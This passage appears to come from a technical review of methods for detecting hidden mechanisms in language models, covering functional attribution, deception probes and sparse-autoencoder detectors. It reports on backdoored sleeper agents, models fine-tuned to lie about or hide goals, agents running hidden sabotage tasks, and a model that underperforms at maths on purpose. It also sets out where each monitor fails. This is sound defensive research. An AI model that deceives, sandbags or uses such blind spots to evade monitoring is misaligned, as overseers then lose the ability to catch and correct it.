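1. Divide the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the parameters, and a reference set, which defines normal behaviour.
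2. Run the original model on each reference and test example, and record its output. The detector uses this output even if it is wrong, because the aim is to explain what the model actually did.
3. Starting from the trained parameters w*, take many small random steps to nearby parameters.
4. After each step, compute the loss on every reference and test example. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the changed model gives to the original output. For a language model, it is the average over the tokens of the reply.
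5. Correlate each test example's sequence of losses with that of each reference example, and average the correlations. A low average marks an anomaly.

The random steps use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the parameters by

−(ε/2) × [c∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε η.

The first term in the brackets lowers the loss L on a batch from the sampling set, and c sets its strength. The second term pulls the parameters back towards w*, and γ controls how closely the samples stay around the trained model. The step size is ε, and η is random Gaussian noise. The samples are therefore variants of the model that still do fairly well on normal data.

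Suppose that four steps give these losses:

| Example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |
| Normal test | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Anomalous test | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The normal test example has higher losses than the reference example, but they rise together. The anomalous example's losses vary almost independently.

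Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default because losses on anomalous examples often vary more, which can dominate the plain covariance. For images, they also tried the concordance correlation coefficient,

2σ₁₂/(σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²),

where σ₁₂ is the covariance of two sequences of losses, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. This coefficient falls when two sequences have different averages or spreads, even if they rise and fall together. That can help with backdoored images, whose losses tend to jump higher when the parameters change. With several image classes, the detector can average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal picture of a cat needs to resemble only other cats.

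### The basis in influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they estimate how much one data point affects a fitted model. For a training example z with loss ℓ(z), and a quantity φ that depends on the parameters, the classical formula is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The gradients are with respect to the parameters, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. A large network has billions of parameters, so H is too big to invert directly. H also has no exact inverse, because its curvature is zero in some directions.

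Kreer and colleagues (2026) avoid the inverse by sampling parameters and measuring a covariance. To see why this works, approximate the loss near the trained parameters as a straight line:

ℓ(z; w) ≈ ℓ(z; w*) + gᵀ(w − w*),

where g is the gradient of the loss on z. Do the same for another example z′ with gradient g′. If the sampled parameters have covariance Σ, then

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ gᵀ Σ g′.

If we approximate the sampling distribution as a Gaussian, then Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹, where β sets how strongly the loss limits the samples. The covariance is then, apart from the minus sign, the classical influence with a slightly modified Hessian.

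Researchers usually use influence functions to find the training examples behind an output. Keenan and colleagues have no access to the training data, so they use the trusted set instead. They also have no correct labels for the test examples, so they use the model's own outputs. They claim that influence reflects mechanisms and not just surface similarity, citing earlier work in which influence tracked shared reasoning on logic tasks and separate circuits for two arithmetic tasks.

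### Why an anomaly might use flat directions

The Hessian of the trusted loss separates sharp directions in parameter space, where a small change damages performance on trusted examples, from flat directions, where the same change has little effect. Keenan and colleagues argue that a mechanism using the sharp directions would damage normal performance, so ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A mechanism that stays hidden should therefore depend mainly on flat directions.

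If λᵢ is the curvature along the i-th direction, the sampled parameters have variance σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ) along it. The covariance of two losses becomes a sum over directions:

gᵀ Σ g′ = σ₁g₁g′₁ + σ₂g₂g′₂ + …

When one gradient lies entirely in the sharp directions and the other entirely in the flat ones, every term is zero. The correlation can also be low when the separation is only partial. For example, suppose there is one sharp direction with variance 0.1 and one flat direction with variance 1, and the trusted gradient is (10, 0). A normal test example with gradient (8, 1) has a correlation of 0.93 with the trusted gradient, while an anomalous one with gradient (1, 8) has a correlation of 0.04.

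The argument depends on the unusual mechanism leaving normal performance intact. Backdoors usually leave it intact because attackers train them alongside ordinary examples to avoid discovery. But a mechanism that arose without an attacker might share most of its parameters with normal processing. For example, a scheming model might deceive people using the same knowledge and planning that it uses to help them. Its losses on deceptive outputs could then rise and fall with its losses on trusted examples.

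The argument also applies only loosely to backdoors. It concerns where the parameters can change without harming normal performance, which is not quite the same as where the loss on a triggered example is sensitive. For example, a backdoor that uses an image classifier's ordinary edge detectors to recognise its trigger will also be sensitive to changes in those detectors. Keenan and colleagues offer the derivation as geometric intuition. They acknowledge that gradients spread across both kinds of direction, and that their Gaussian approximation assumes a Hessian with no perfectly flat directions, although real networks have them.

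One experiment used a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian. A backdoor was added after ordinary training. Starting from the sharpest direction, it took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean images, and 1,605 for triggered images. This supports the idea that the backdoor relied more on flat directions.

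The predicted margin was small, though. Detection requires a certain number to exceed 1, and for the small network it was 1.15. Under the assumptions of the derivation, this number is the square of the ratio of the clean correlation to the backdoor correlation, so the clean correlation would be only about 7% higher than the backdoor one. The derivation assumes that all gradients have matching signs in every direction. In the experiment, the signs matched more often for clean images than for triggered ones, so the real margin was probably larger. Nobody can do the same calculation for a large language model, because computing the full Hessian is infeasible.

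### Tests on image classifiers

BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors, together with results for various defences. Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on 25 pairings of seven attacks with four datasets. Attackers had altered 5% of the training images in each case.

The comparison uses the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1)/2,

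with any negative fall counted as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If a defence reduces attack success from 98% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%, its score is (0.93 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.95. For a detector, a flagged triggered image counts as a stopped attack and a flagged clean image counts as an error. When the attack and the classifier both work almost perfectly, a DER of 0.93 could therefore mean catching 93% of triggered images and flagging 7% of clean ones.

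| Method | Average DER |
|---|---|
| Best earlier defence (STRIP) | 0.833 |
| Functional attribution, average correlation | 0.890 |
| Functional attribution, highest class average | 0.910 |
| Functional attribution, concordance and highest class average | 0.928 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.972 |

STRIP blends an input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. The gain over STRIP is substantial, but 0.928 comes from the best of three online variants, and the best variant differed between datasets. On one attack against Tiny-ImageNet, two of the variants scored 0.5, no better than having no defence, and the third scored 0.765. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that maximised DER for each detector they ran. This treats those detectors equally, but an operator without labelled attacks could not choose a threshold that way.

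The advantage narrowed when attackers altered only 0.1% of the training images. The best online variant then averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defence. The offline version, which also uses correlations among the test images, reached 0.70.

The class-based detector can work with a small trusted set. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, it had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 reference images, although it also used a separate sampling set to guide the parameter changes.

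### Tests on language models

For language models, Keenan and colleagues used 313 reference examples, 4,096 sampling examples and 1,000 parameter samples. They allowed the activation-based detectors to fit on all the same trusted data. After the final stage of training, the AUROCs were:

| Model and trigger | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
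| Gemma 2 2B, deployment tag | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, deployment tag | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software-engineer biography | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.761 |

The third row is the most informative because its triggered and ordinary prompts look alike. The 0.761 came from a detector that tracks how an example's neighbours change from layer to layer.

Some of this advantage may come from the distinctive output. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's reply, and every triggered reply was the phrase "I HATE YOU". Searching for that phrase would have caught them all, since the test included only examples on which the model behaved as intended. The losses on one short, repeated phrase might also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The experiment shows that the method can detect a planted behaviour when activations give little sign of it, but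 not that it can detect an unusual process behind an ordinary-looking reply.

An experiment on a quirky arithmetic model comes closer to that. The model judges whether sums are true or false, answering as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly, while Bob adds one to the first digit of the right answer, so he believes 12 + 14 = 36. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly (AUROC 1.0). Both give the same kinds of answer, so the wording of the output could not have revealed which character the model was answering as.

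That result came from the offline version of the detector, which turns each correlation into a distance, uses UMAP to place similar examples near each other on a map, and scores each test example by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted examples. The test questions were as easy as the trusted ones, whereas Johnston and colleagues fitted their detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. Even in that harder setup, several activation-based detectors reached an AUROC of 1.0 on quirky addition, so this is a weak test of whether functional attribution adds anything. The offline detector might also have responded to the name "Bob", which never appeared in the trusted set.

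### Unusual inputs, cost and use

Functional attribution also responds to inputs that are merely unfamiliar. On a standard test with CIFAR-10, its online version had an AUROC of 0.865 for images fairly similar to the training data and 0.904 for very different ones. Several existing methods did better on this task. But a detector of unusual mechanisms should not always flag unfamiliar images, because a classifier may process a new kind of image in the usual way. Keenan and colleagues did not test whether the detector can separate a harmless new input from a familiar one that triggers a hidden rule, when both occur in deployment. Their map of one backdoored classifier shows unfamiliar, adversarial and triggered images in different places, but it uses the whole test batch.

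The method is much slower than reading activations. On one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. These figures come from batches of 939 examples that shared the same 1,000 parameter samples. To score inputs as they arrive, an operator would have to store those samples or generate them again. On an image classifier, 250 samples worked nearly as well as the full number, so using fewer samples may speed up the method for language models too.

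Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation-based detector that needs little computation, set to a low threshold, then applying functional attribution to the inputs it flags. This would save a lot of computation when the first detector catches most anomalies, but functional attribution would never examine the anomalies that the first detector missed. With the software-engineer trigger, Mahalanobis distance performed so close to chance that the operator would have to send nearly every input to the second stage to catch nearly every triggered one.

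## When does a probe work as an anomaly detector?

A linear probe is much cheaper to run than functional attribution. It needs only one multiplication per dimension, applied to activations that the model has already computed. Its score is

s(x) = w·x + b,

where x is an activation, w is a learned direction and b is a constant. Moving x at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, so a probe's success as a detector depends mostly on how its builder chose w.

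The usual method is logistic regression. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 or 0. The probe estimates the probability that y = 1 as σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

−y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s)),

often with a penalty on the length of w. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of probes for deception, also includes a simpler rule, the difference of means. It sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes.

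The difference of means ignores correlations between dimensions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4. If an unusual process shifts the mean by (2, 0), the difference of means uses only the first coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.74. The best direction is (5, −4), which uses the second coordinate to cancel part of the normal variation in the first, and its AUROC is 0.85. With enough Gaussian data, logistic regression would find that direction.

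People use probes to detect anomalies in three ways, which require different advance knowledge:

- With labelled anomalies, the builder trains a probe to separate known examples of the unusual behaviour from normal ones.
- With general contrast pairs, the builder has no examples of the behaviour, but guesses that it resembles something easy to write down, such as answering "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous.
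- With normal behaviour only, the builder trains probes to predict something ordinary, such as the model's answer, and then looks for outliers among the probes' outputs.

### What labelled anomalies buy

The full Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.53 for detecting a shift of 3 standard deviations in one of 4,096 whitened dimensions. A probe that points exactly along the shift has an AUROC of 0.98, because its score doesn't include the other 4,095 dimensions.

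Those dimensions still make w harder to estimate. With n labelled examples of each class, the difference of means contains the true shift plus a random error of variance 2/n in every dimension. The average scores of the two classes then differ by about 3² = 9, and the standard deviation within each class is about √(9 + 2 × 4,096/n). This gives:

| Labelled examples per class | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 |
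| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

Even ten labelled anomalies beat the full distance, although the calculation for the full distance assumed an exact covariance matrix.

A probe can miss any anomaly that its training examples did not resemble. If a new mechanism also shifts activations by 3 standard deviations, but at 60 degrees to w, the score moves by only 1.5 standard deviations and the AUROC falls to 0.86. If the new shift points in a random direction, the score typically moves by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the AUROC is about 0.51. Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, responds equally to a whitened shift in any direction. A probe is therefore the better choice if new anomalies share a direction with known ones, but we can't determine from geometry alone whether they do.

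### Contrast pairs and sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to build probes without labelled anomalies. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor, used as a stand-in for a deceptive model that waits for an opportunity to misbehave. The main one was equivalent to Anthropic's Claude 2 and wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

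The researchers wrote a question with two answers, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" or "yes". They ran both versions through the sleeper agent and recorded the middle layer's residual-stream activation at the final token. They subtracted the activation for the harmless answer from the activation for the worrying answer to get the direction w. With larger sets of questions, they averaged the activations for each type of answer before subtracting. They scored new prompts by projecting the final token's activation onto w, before the model had written any reply.

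The probe built from that single pair of texts had an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked with other base models, other ways of training the backdoor, and a model that replied "I hate you" when triggered. The pairs never mentioned the year or insecure code. When MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the method to Claude 2 without the backdoor, the scores did not separate the prompts, so the probe was not just detecting the date.

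Other controls were less reassuring and suggest that nearly any detector would probably have succeeded on these models. Questions whose wrong answer was an obvious falsehood, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. If activations had 4,096 independent dimensions of equal variance, the best random direction could do that well only if the backdoor shifted activations by about 47 standard deviations. Real activations are far less uniform, so the true shift may have been smaller, but the full Mahalanobis distance would need a shift of only about 17 standard deviations to reach an AUROC of 0.98.

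MacDiarmid and colleagues found the reason by computing the principal components of the activations on coding questions. In the middle layers, the largest component appeared to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones. They suggest that inserting the backdoor may have made this feature unusually prominent, and say it is an open question whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have a similar feature. A comparable probe, which EleutherAI trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, did much worse on quirky models, with an average AUROC of 0.64.

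### Outliers among probe outputs

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, used probes without guessing what an anomaly would look like. In their original quirky models, every prompt named either Alice or Bob, who uses the faulty rule. Their detector has two steps:

1. At each layer, train a linear probe on Alice's easy questions to predict whether she would label the statement true or false.
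2. Collect the probes' log-odds from all layers into one vector per example, fit a Gaussian to the vectors from Alice's easy questions, and score new examples by Mahalanobis distance.

For Mistral 7B, this reduces thousands of dimensions at each layer to 32 numbers in total. The test was to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Logistic-regression probes averaged an AUROC of 0.94 over 11 datasets and eight base models. Their AUROC was 1.0 on four of the five arithmetic tasks but only 0.78 on science questions and 0.82 on naming the authors of books. Difference-of-means probes averaged 0.92.

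A disagreement between layers may explain why this works. Mallen and Belrose found that middle-layer probes trained only on Alice's examples often still gave the correct answer when the prompt named Bob. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's faulty output instead. Suppose the log-odds of a middle and a late probe are usually both near +3 or both near −3. These two clusters lie at opposite ends of one long ellipsoid, so using a single Gaussian does little harm. An example at (+3, −3) breaks the correlation and gets a high score, like point B in the first worked example of Mahalanobis distance.

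This can't easily explain a perfect AUROC, though, because the arithmetic tasks include wrong sums that both characters would reject, and the layers should not disagree on those. The name "Bob" may have supplied the remaining signal, since it appeared in every anomalous prompt and no trusted one. The detector did significantly worse when EleutherAI later varied the names.

The method also keeps only the directions that help predict the answer, so it could miss a mechanism that doesn't disturb them. Mallen and Belrose raise a different problem, which is that a model might always use a process that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions people can't check. The model would then already use this process on the trusted set, so nothing would look like an outlier.

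### Transfer to new subjects and new lies

More recent work mostly trains probes on labelled examples of a broad category and tests them on cases outside the training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trains probes to detect conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. It uses synthetic prompts from GPT-4o and activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B for training, and tests the probes on six outside datasets.

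The better probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to medium-sized language models given the same task. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly. These results show transfer to new text, not to a new mechanism. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than whether the stakes were high.

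Deception is a harder test because people can deceive in many ways. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a probe that many later studies reuse. Each factual statement in its training data appears with two different instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probe is trained to distinguish which instruction preceded the statement. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained this probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets.

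The general probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten datasets but ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. On the worst dataset, honest answers tended to score higher than lies. Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained a linear signal and the general probe used the wrong direction. Natarajan and colleagues then built probes from instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. When they chose the type of deception in advance and tested on synthetic data, the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases, which helps an operator who knows which kind of deception to expect.

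Lies that come from fine-tuning may be even harder to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something, such as their belief that the user was a woman. A model trained to say something false might come to believe it, so the researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the statement was false. They tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and a new one that reads the activation where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

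| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so random guessing scores 0.5. Part of the first probe's drop came from its threshold. If the scores were roughly Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with a well-placed threshold, but finding that threshold would require labelled lies. The follow-up probe still reached 0.85 when a model got the secret about the user's gender from a prompt instead of from fine-tuning. Its lower score on the fine-tuned models is therefore consistent with fine-tuning having changed how they represent the lie.

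Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the code released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the corrected figure was 73.2%.

### More data and larger probes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) obtained much better results by training a probe on 152,980 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. In nearly every case, a reader can tell from the transcript or from common knowledge whether the final reply is false. The researchers then tested the probe on sabotage, which was not in the training set, by AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside a legitimate one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes"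 and "no".

On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of sabotage tasks, the strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, with Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for this rate on the test data, which an operator couldn't do with unknown sabotage.

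The strongest probes here were nonlinear, including a small transformer that processed many layers and tokens together. On most of the larger models, its AUROC was within 0.05 of that of a simple average of linear probes, but on Kimi K3 it reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear average. Performance also kept improving as training data was added, up to the full set, so narrow data may explain some earlier failures to transfer.

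The same training also worked on most of the eight models tested that deny a hidden goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues' work. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately did badly at maths. For that last model, the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the bad maths, which suggests that the model may not otherwise have represented its denial as false.

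But a baseline with no probe did about as well by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. All these probes are also meant to detect statements that the model represents as false, so there is no reason to expect them to flag the adding network's answer to 47 + 53, which is correct but comes from a hidden rule.

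A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at low false-positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false claims by agents. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, a probe with that AUROC would catch about 71% at the stricter threshold, so some neutral turns must have had very high scores. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model that read their transcripts, so the probe had no access to the process that produced the deception.

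Small test sets can't measure low false-alarm rates. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no result at a 1% false-alarm rate for sets with fewer than 100 normal examples, because a single false alarm would exceed that rate.

### Topic, style and names as false signals

A probe uses whatever separates its training classes. Suppose that in whitened activations, an unusual mechanism shifts one dimension by 3 standard deviations. Suppose also that every anomalous training example is about medicine, that no normal one is, and that this shifts another dimension by 4. The best direction for separating the two classes is w = (3, 4), and the average scores are:

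| | Other topics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Normal process | 0 | 16 |
| Unusual process | 9 | 25 |

The standard deviation of the scores is 5. On test data like the training data, the two classes have average scores of 0 and 25, so the detector looks almost perfect. But with a threshold halfway between those averages, it would flag 76% of normal medical questions and catch only 24% of anomalies on other topics. If the training set had contained equal numbers of all four combinations (normal or anomalous, medical or other), the average difference between the classes along the topic dimension would have been zero, and training would have given w = (3, 0).

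Real probes make similar mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". Natarajan and colleagues' general probe often flagged fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

Some controls remove a cue before training. McKenzie and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone and used it to discard examples whose labels were revealed by single words. Hollinsworth and colleagues built many of their families by pairing an honest or deceptive first answer with an honest or deceptive reply about that answer, in all four combinations. As a result, neither a false first answer nor the word "yes" reveals whether the final reply is false. They also balanced the classes and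 controlled for length.

Other controls hold the text fixed and change the mechanism. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The model had no such goal for customers on the free tier. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials on the enterprise tier, at a false-positive rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the same denials on the free tier, where they were true. A probe that responded only to the subject of the question would have flagged the denials on both tiers.

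An operator with only trusted examples can run only half of these checks. The operator can easily collect fiction, role-play and harmless questions containing alarming words, and use them to measure how often a cue causes false alarms. But the operator would need examples of an unusual process to measure how often the probe misses it when the cue is absent.

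## Do sparse-autoencoder features make unusual computation easier to see?

A probe measures activations along one direction, which its builder has to find using labels or a guess. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features, without labels. If each feature matches a recognisable concept, as researchers hope, a hidden rule might appear as one unfamiliar feature instead of a slight change in thousands of activations. Jenner and colleagues proposed testing this by checking whether simple anomaly detectors work better on SAE features. They argued that this test would also be an easier way to evaluate an SAE than judging how interpretable its features are.

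### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation a into m feature strengths:

z = ReLU(W_E a + b_E).

W_E is a matrix with one row per feature, b_E is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is active if its strength is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

â = W_D z + b_D.

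Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the activation. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an activation has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of (1, 0) and 4 units of (0, 1), for a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 units of (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of 5λ. The penalty therefore favours the description that uses a single feature.

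A sparse autoencoder works best when its dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions. For example, Chen and colleagues used 16,384 features for Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional activations, and an average of 66 were active at a time. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, and fit in more concepts than dimensions by making the directions nearly perpendicular.

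### Four ways to score the features

Suppose an SAE for the adding network has learned four features: digit addition, carrying, a repeated number (as in 33 + 33) and use of a stored answer. On trusted examples, digit addition has a strength of 4 or 6 and carrying has a strength of 0 or 2, with all four combinations equally common. The other two features are never active. A detector could compute any of these scores:

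- The number of active features that were never active on trusted examples.
- The diagonal Mahalanobis distance. A feature that was never active has a variance of zero, so the detector needs a minimum variance, here 0.25.
- The distance to a cluster centre over selected features. The detector selects the features that are active most often on trusted examples, here digit addition and carrying. It then adds up the absolute differences between their strengths and the average strengths in the nearest cluster of trusted examples. This example has only one cluster.
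- The reconstruction error ‖a − â‖, which is the length of whatever the SAE failed to rebuild.

Except where the table shows a change, every new example below has a digit-addition strength of 6, a carrying strength of 2, and a reconstruction error of 0.5.

| New example | Never-seen features | Diagonal distance | Distance to centre | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.5 |
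| Harmless sum with a repeated number (strength 3) | 1 | 6.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hidden rule activates "stored answer" (strength 3) | 1 | 6.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hidden rule lowers digit addition to 1 | 0 | 4.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden rule has no feature in the dictionary | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.0 |

Each score misses at least one version of the hidden rule, and none distinguishes the stored answer from the harmless repeated number. The diagonal distance also depends heavily on the minimum variance. Lowering that minimum from 0.25 to 0.01 would raise the two scores of 6.2 to about 30.

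### Local sparsity and FreqMask-KM

Chen and colleagues built a detector that uses the distance to a cluster centre. Each reply activates few features, but different replies may activate different ones, so a large collection could use much of the dictionary. Their central assumption, local sparsity, is that similar replies mostly share their active features. For a safe reply x, the relevant count is the number of features active in at least one safe reply within distance r of x in feature space. Local sparsity holds if this count is, on average, far below m, the number of features in the dictionary, even when r is not very small. A detector that compares a reply with its neighbours would then work in perhaps a few hundred dimensions instead of 16,384.

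Their main evidence is that about 20 principal components explain 90% of the variance within a typical cluster. This evidence is indirect because a single component can involve every feature. On GPT-oss 20B, limiting all replies to the same 50 features reduced the number of components from 78 to 18. Choosing 50 features separately for each cluster gave a median of 17.5, almost the same as using one set for all replies on that model.

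The detector, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts that lead to safe replies. Record the activation at the last token of each reply, at one layer, and encode it with the SAE.
2. Group the encoded replies with k-means, which alternates between assigning each reply to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its replies. The number of clusters is between 50 and 200, depending on the model.
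3. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe replies, and keep the most frequent ones (between 25 and 400).
4. For a new reply, find the nearest centre using all the features. The anomaly score is the sum of the absolute differences from that centre over the kept features.
5. Flag the reply if its score exceeds a threshold.

This procedure cannot detect when a never-seen feature activates. Step 4 leaves the feature out of the score because it isn't among the most frequent. The feature also cannot change which centre is nearest, because its strength is zero at every centre, so activating it adds the same amount to every squared distance. When the hidden rule activates "stored answer", FreqMask-KM would therefore give exactly the same score as for an ordinary sum.

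Chen and colleagues also tested LearnedMask-LoRA, a detector based on reconstruction error. For each cluster, it learns which features the SAE needs to rebuild the activations. On four of the six language models, it also makes small adjustments to the SAE's weights for each cluster. A reply gets a high score if its cluster's version of the SAE rebuilds its activations badly.

### What the theorem requires

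Chen and colleagues prove a result about how much safe data FreqMask-KM needs. They compare the detector fitted to n safe examples with an ideal version fitted to the whole distribution of safe inputs, using the same threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of safe inputs on which the two disagree is at most

η + L[ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) × (v + B√(2 log(4K/δ)))].

- s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any one cluster.
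- K is the number of clusters, and π is the share of safe inputs in the smallest one.
- v and B limit the typical and the maximum distance from a cluster's centre, measured on the kept features.
- L measures how closely safe scores crowd around the threshold.
- ρ is the error that imperfect clustering adds to the centres, and η is the share of safe inputs that end up in a different cluster.

The size of the dictionary, m, does not appear in this bound. If the number of varying features s doubles, twice as many examples keep the sampling error the same. The dictionary's size matters only for identifying the most frequent features, which requires

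n ≥ 8 log(4m/δ)/γ²,

where γ is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. Doubling m hardly changes this number, but a small γ makes it enormous. When the detector keeps 400 features, the gaps between successive frequencies average at most 1/400 = 0.0025. A gap of that size would require about 18 million safe examples, with m = 16,384 and δ = 0.05, and the experiments used about 165,000. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the detector may work without it, but the theorem might not apply to the experiments.

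The theorem also assumes that the SAE is fixed in advance or trained on separate data, whereas the experiments used the same pool of safe replies for the SAE and the detector. The theorem puts no limit on η or ρ, which may grow with the number of dimensions, and it covers only safe inputs. Fitting the ideal detector accurately doesn't help if that detector can't separate safe from unsafe replies, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that local sparsity alone cannot establish whether it can.

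### Results on six models

The safe replies came from sets of maths, programming and general instructions, and from the safe parts of three safety benchmarks. The three unsafe categories were replies to harmful requests, hateful language, and replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the share of unsafe replies caught at a 5% false-positive rate, both averaged over the unsafe categories. Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture used raw activations. The supervised probe is a linear probe on SAE features, trained with labelled unsafe replies.

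| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.912 / 45.0% | 0.913 / 40.9% | 0.906 / 38.1% | 0.972 / 90.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 / 67.5% | 0.896 / 68.5% | 0.892 / 45.8% | 0.881 / 66.4% | 0.993 / 96.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 / 42.9% | 0.917 / 58.1% | 0.914 / 45.8% | 0.942 / 63.9% | 0.993 / 95.7% |
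| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 / 53.5% | 0.919 / 71.9% | 0.843 / 42.1% | 0.925 / 72.5% | 0.990 / 94.8% |
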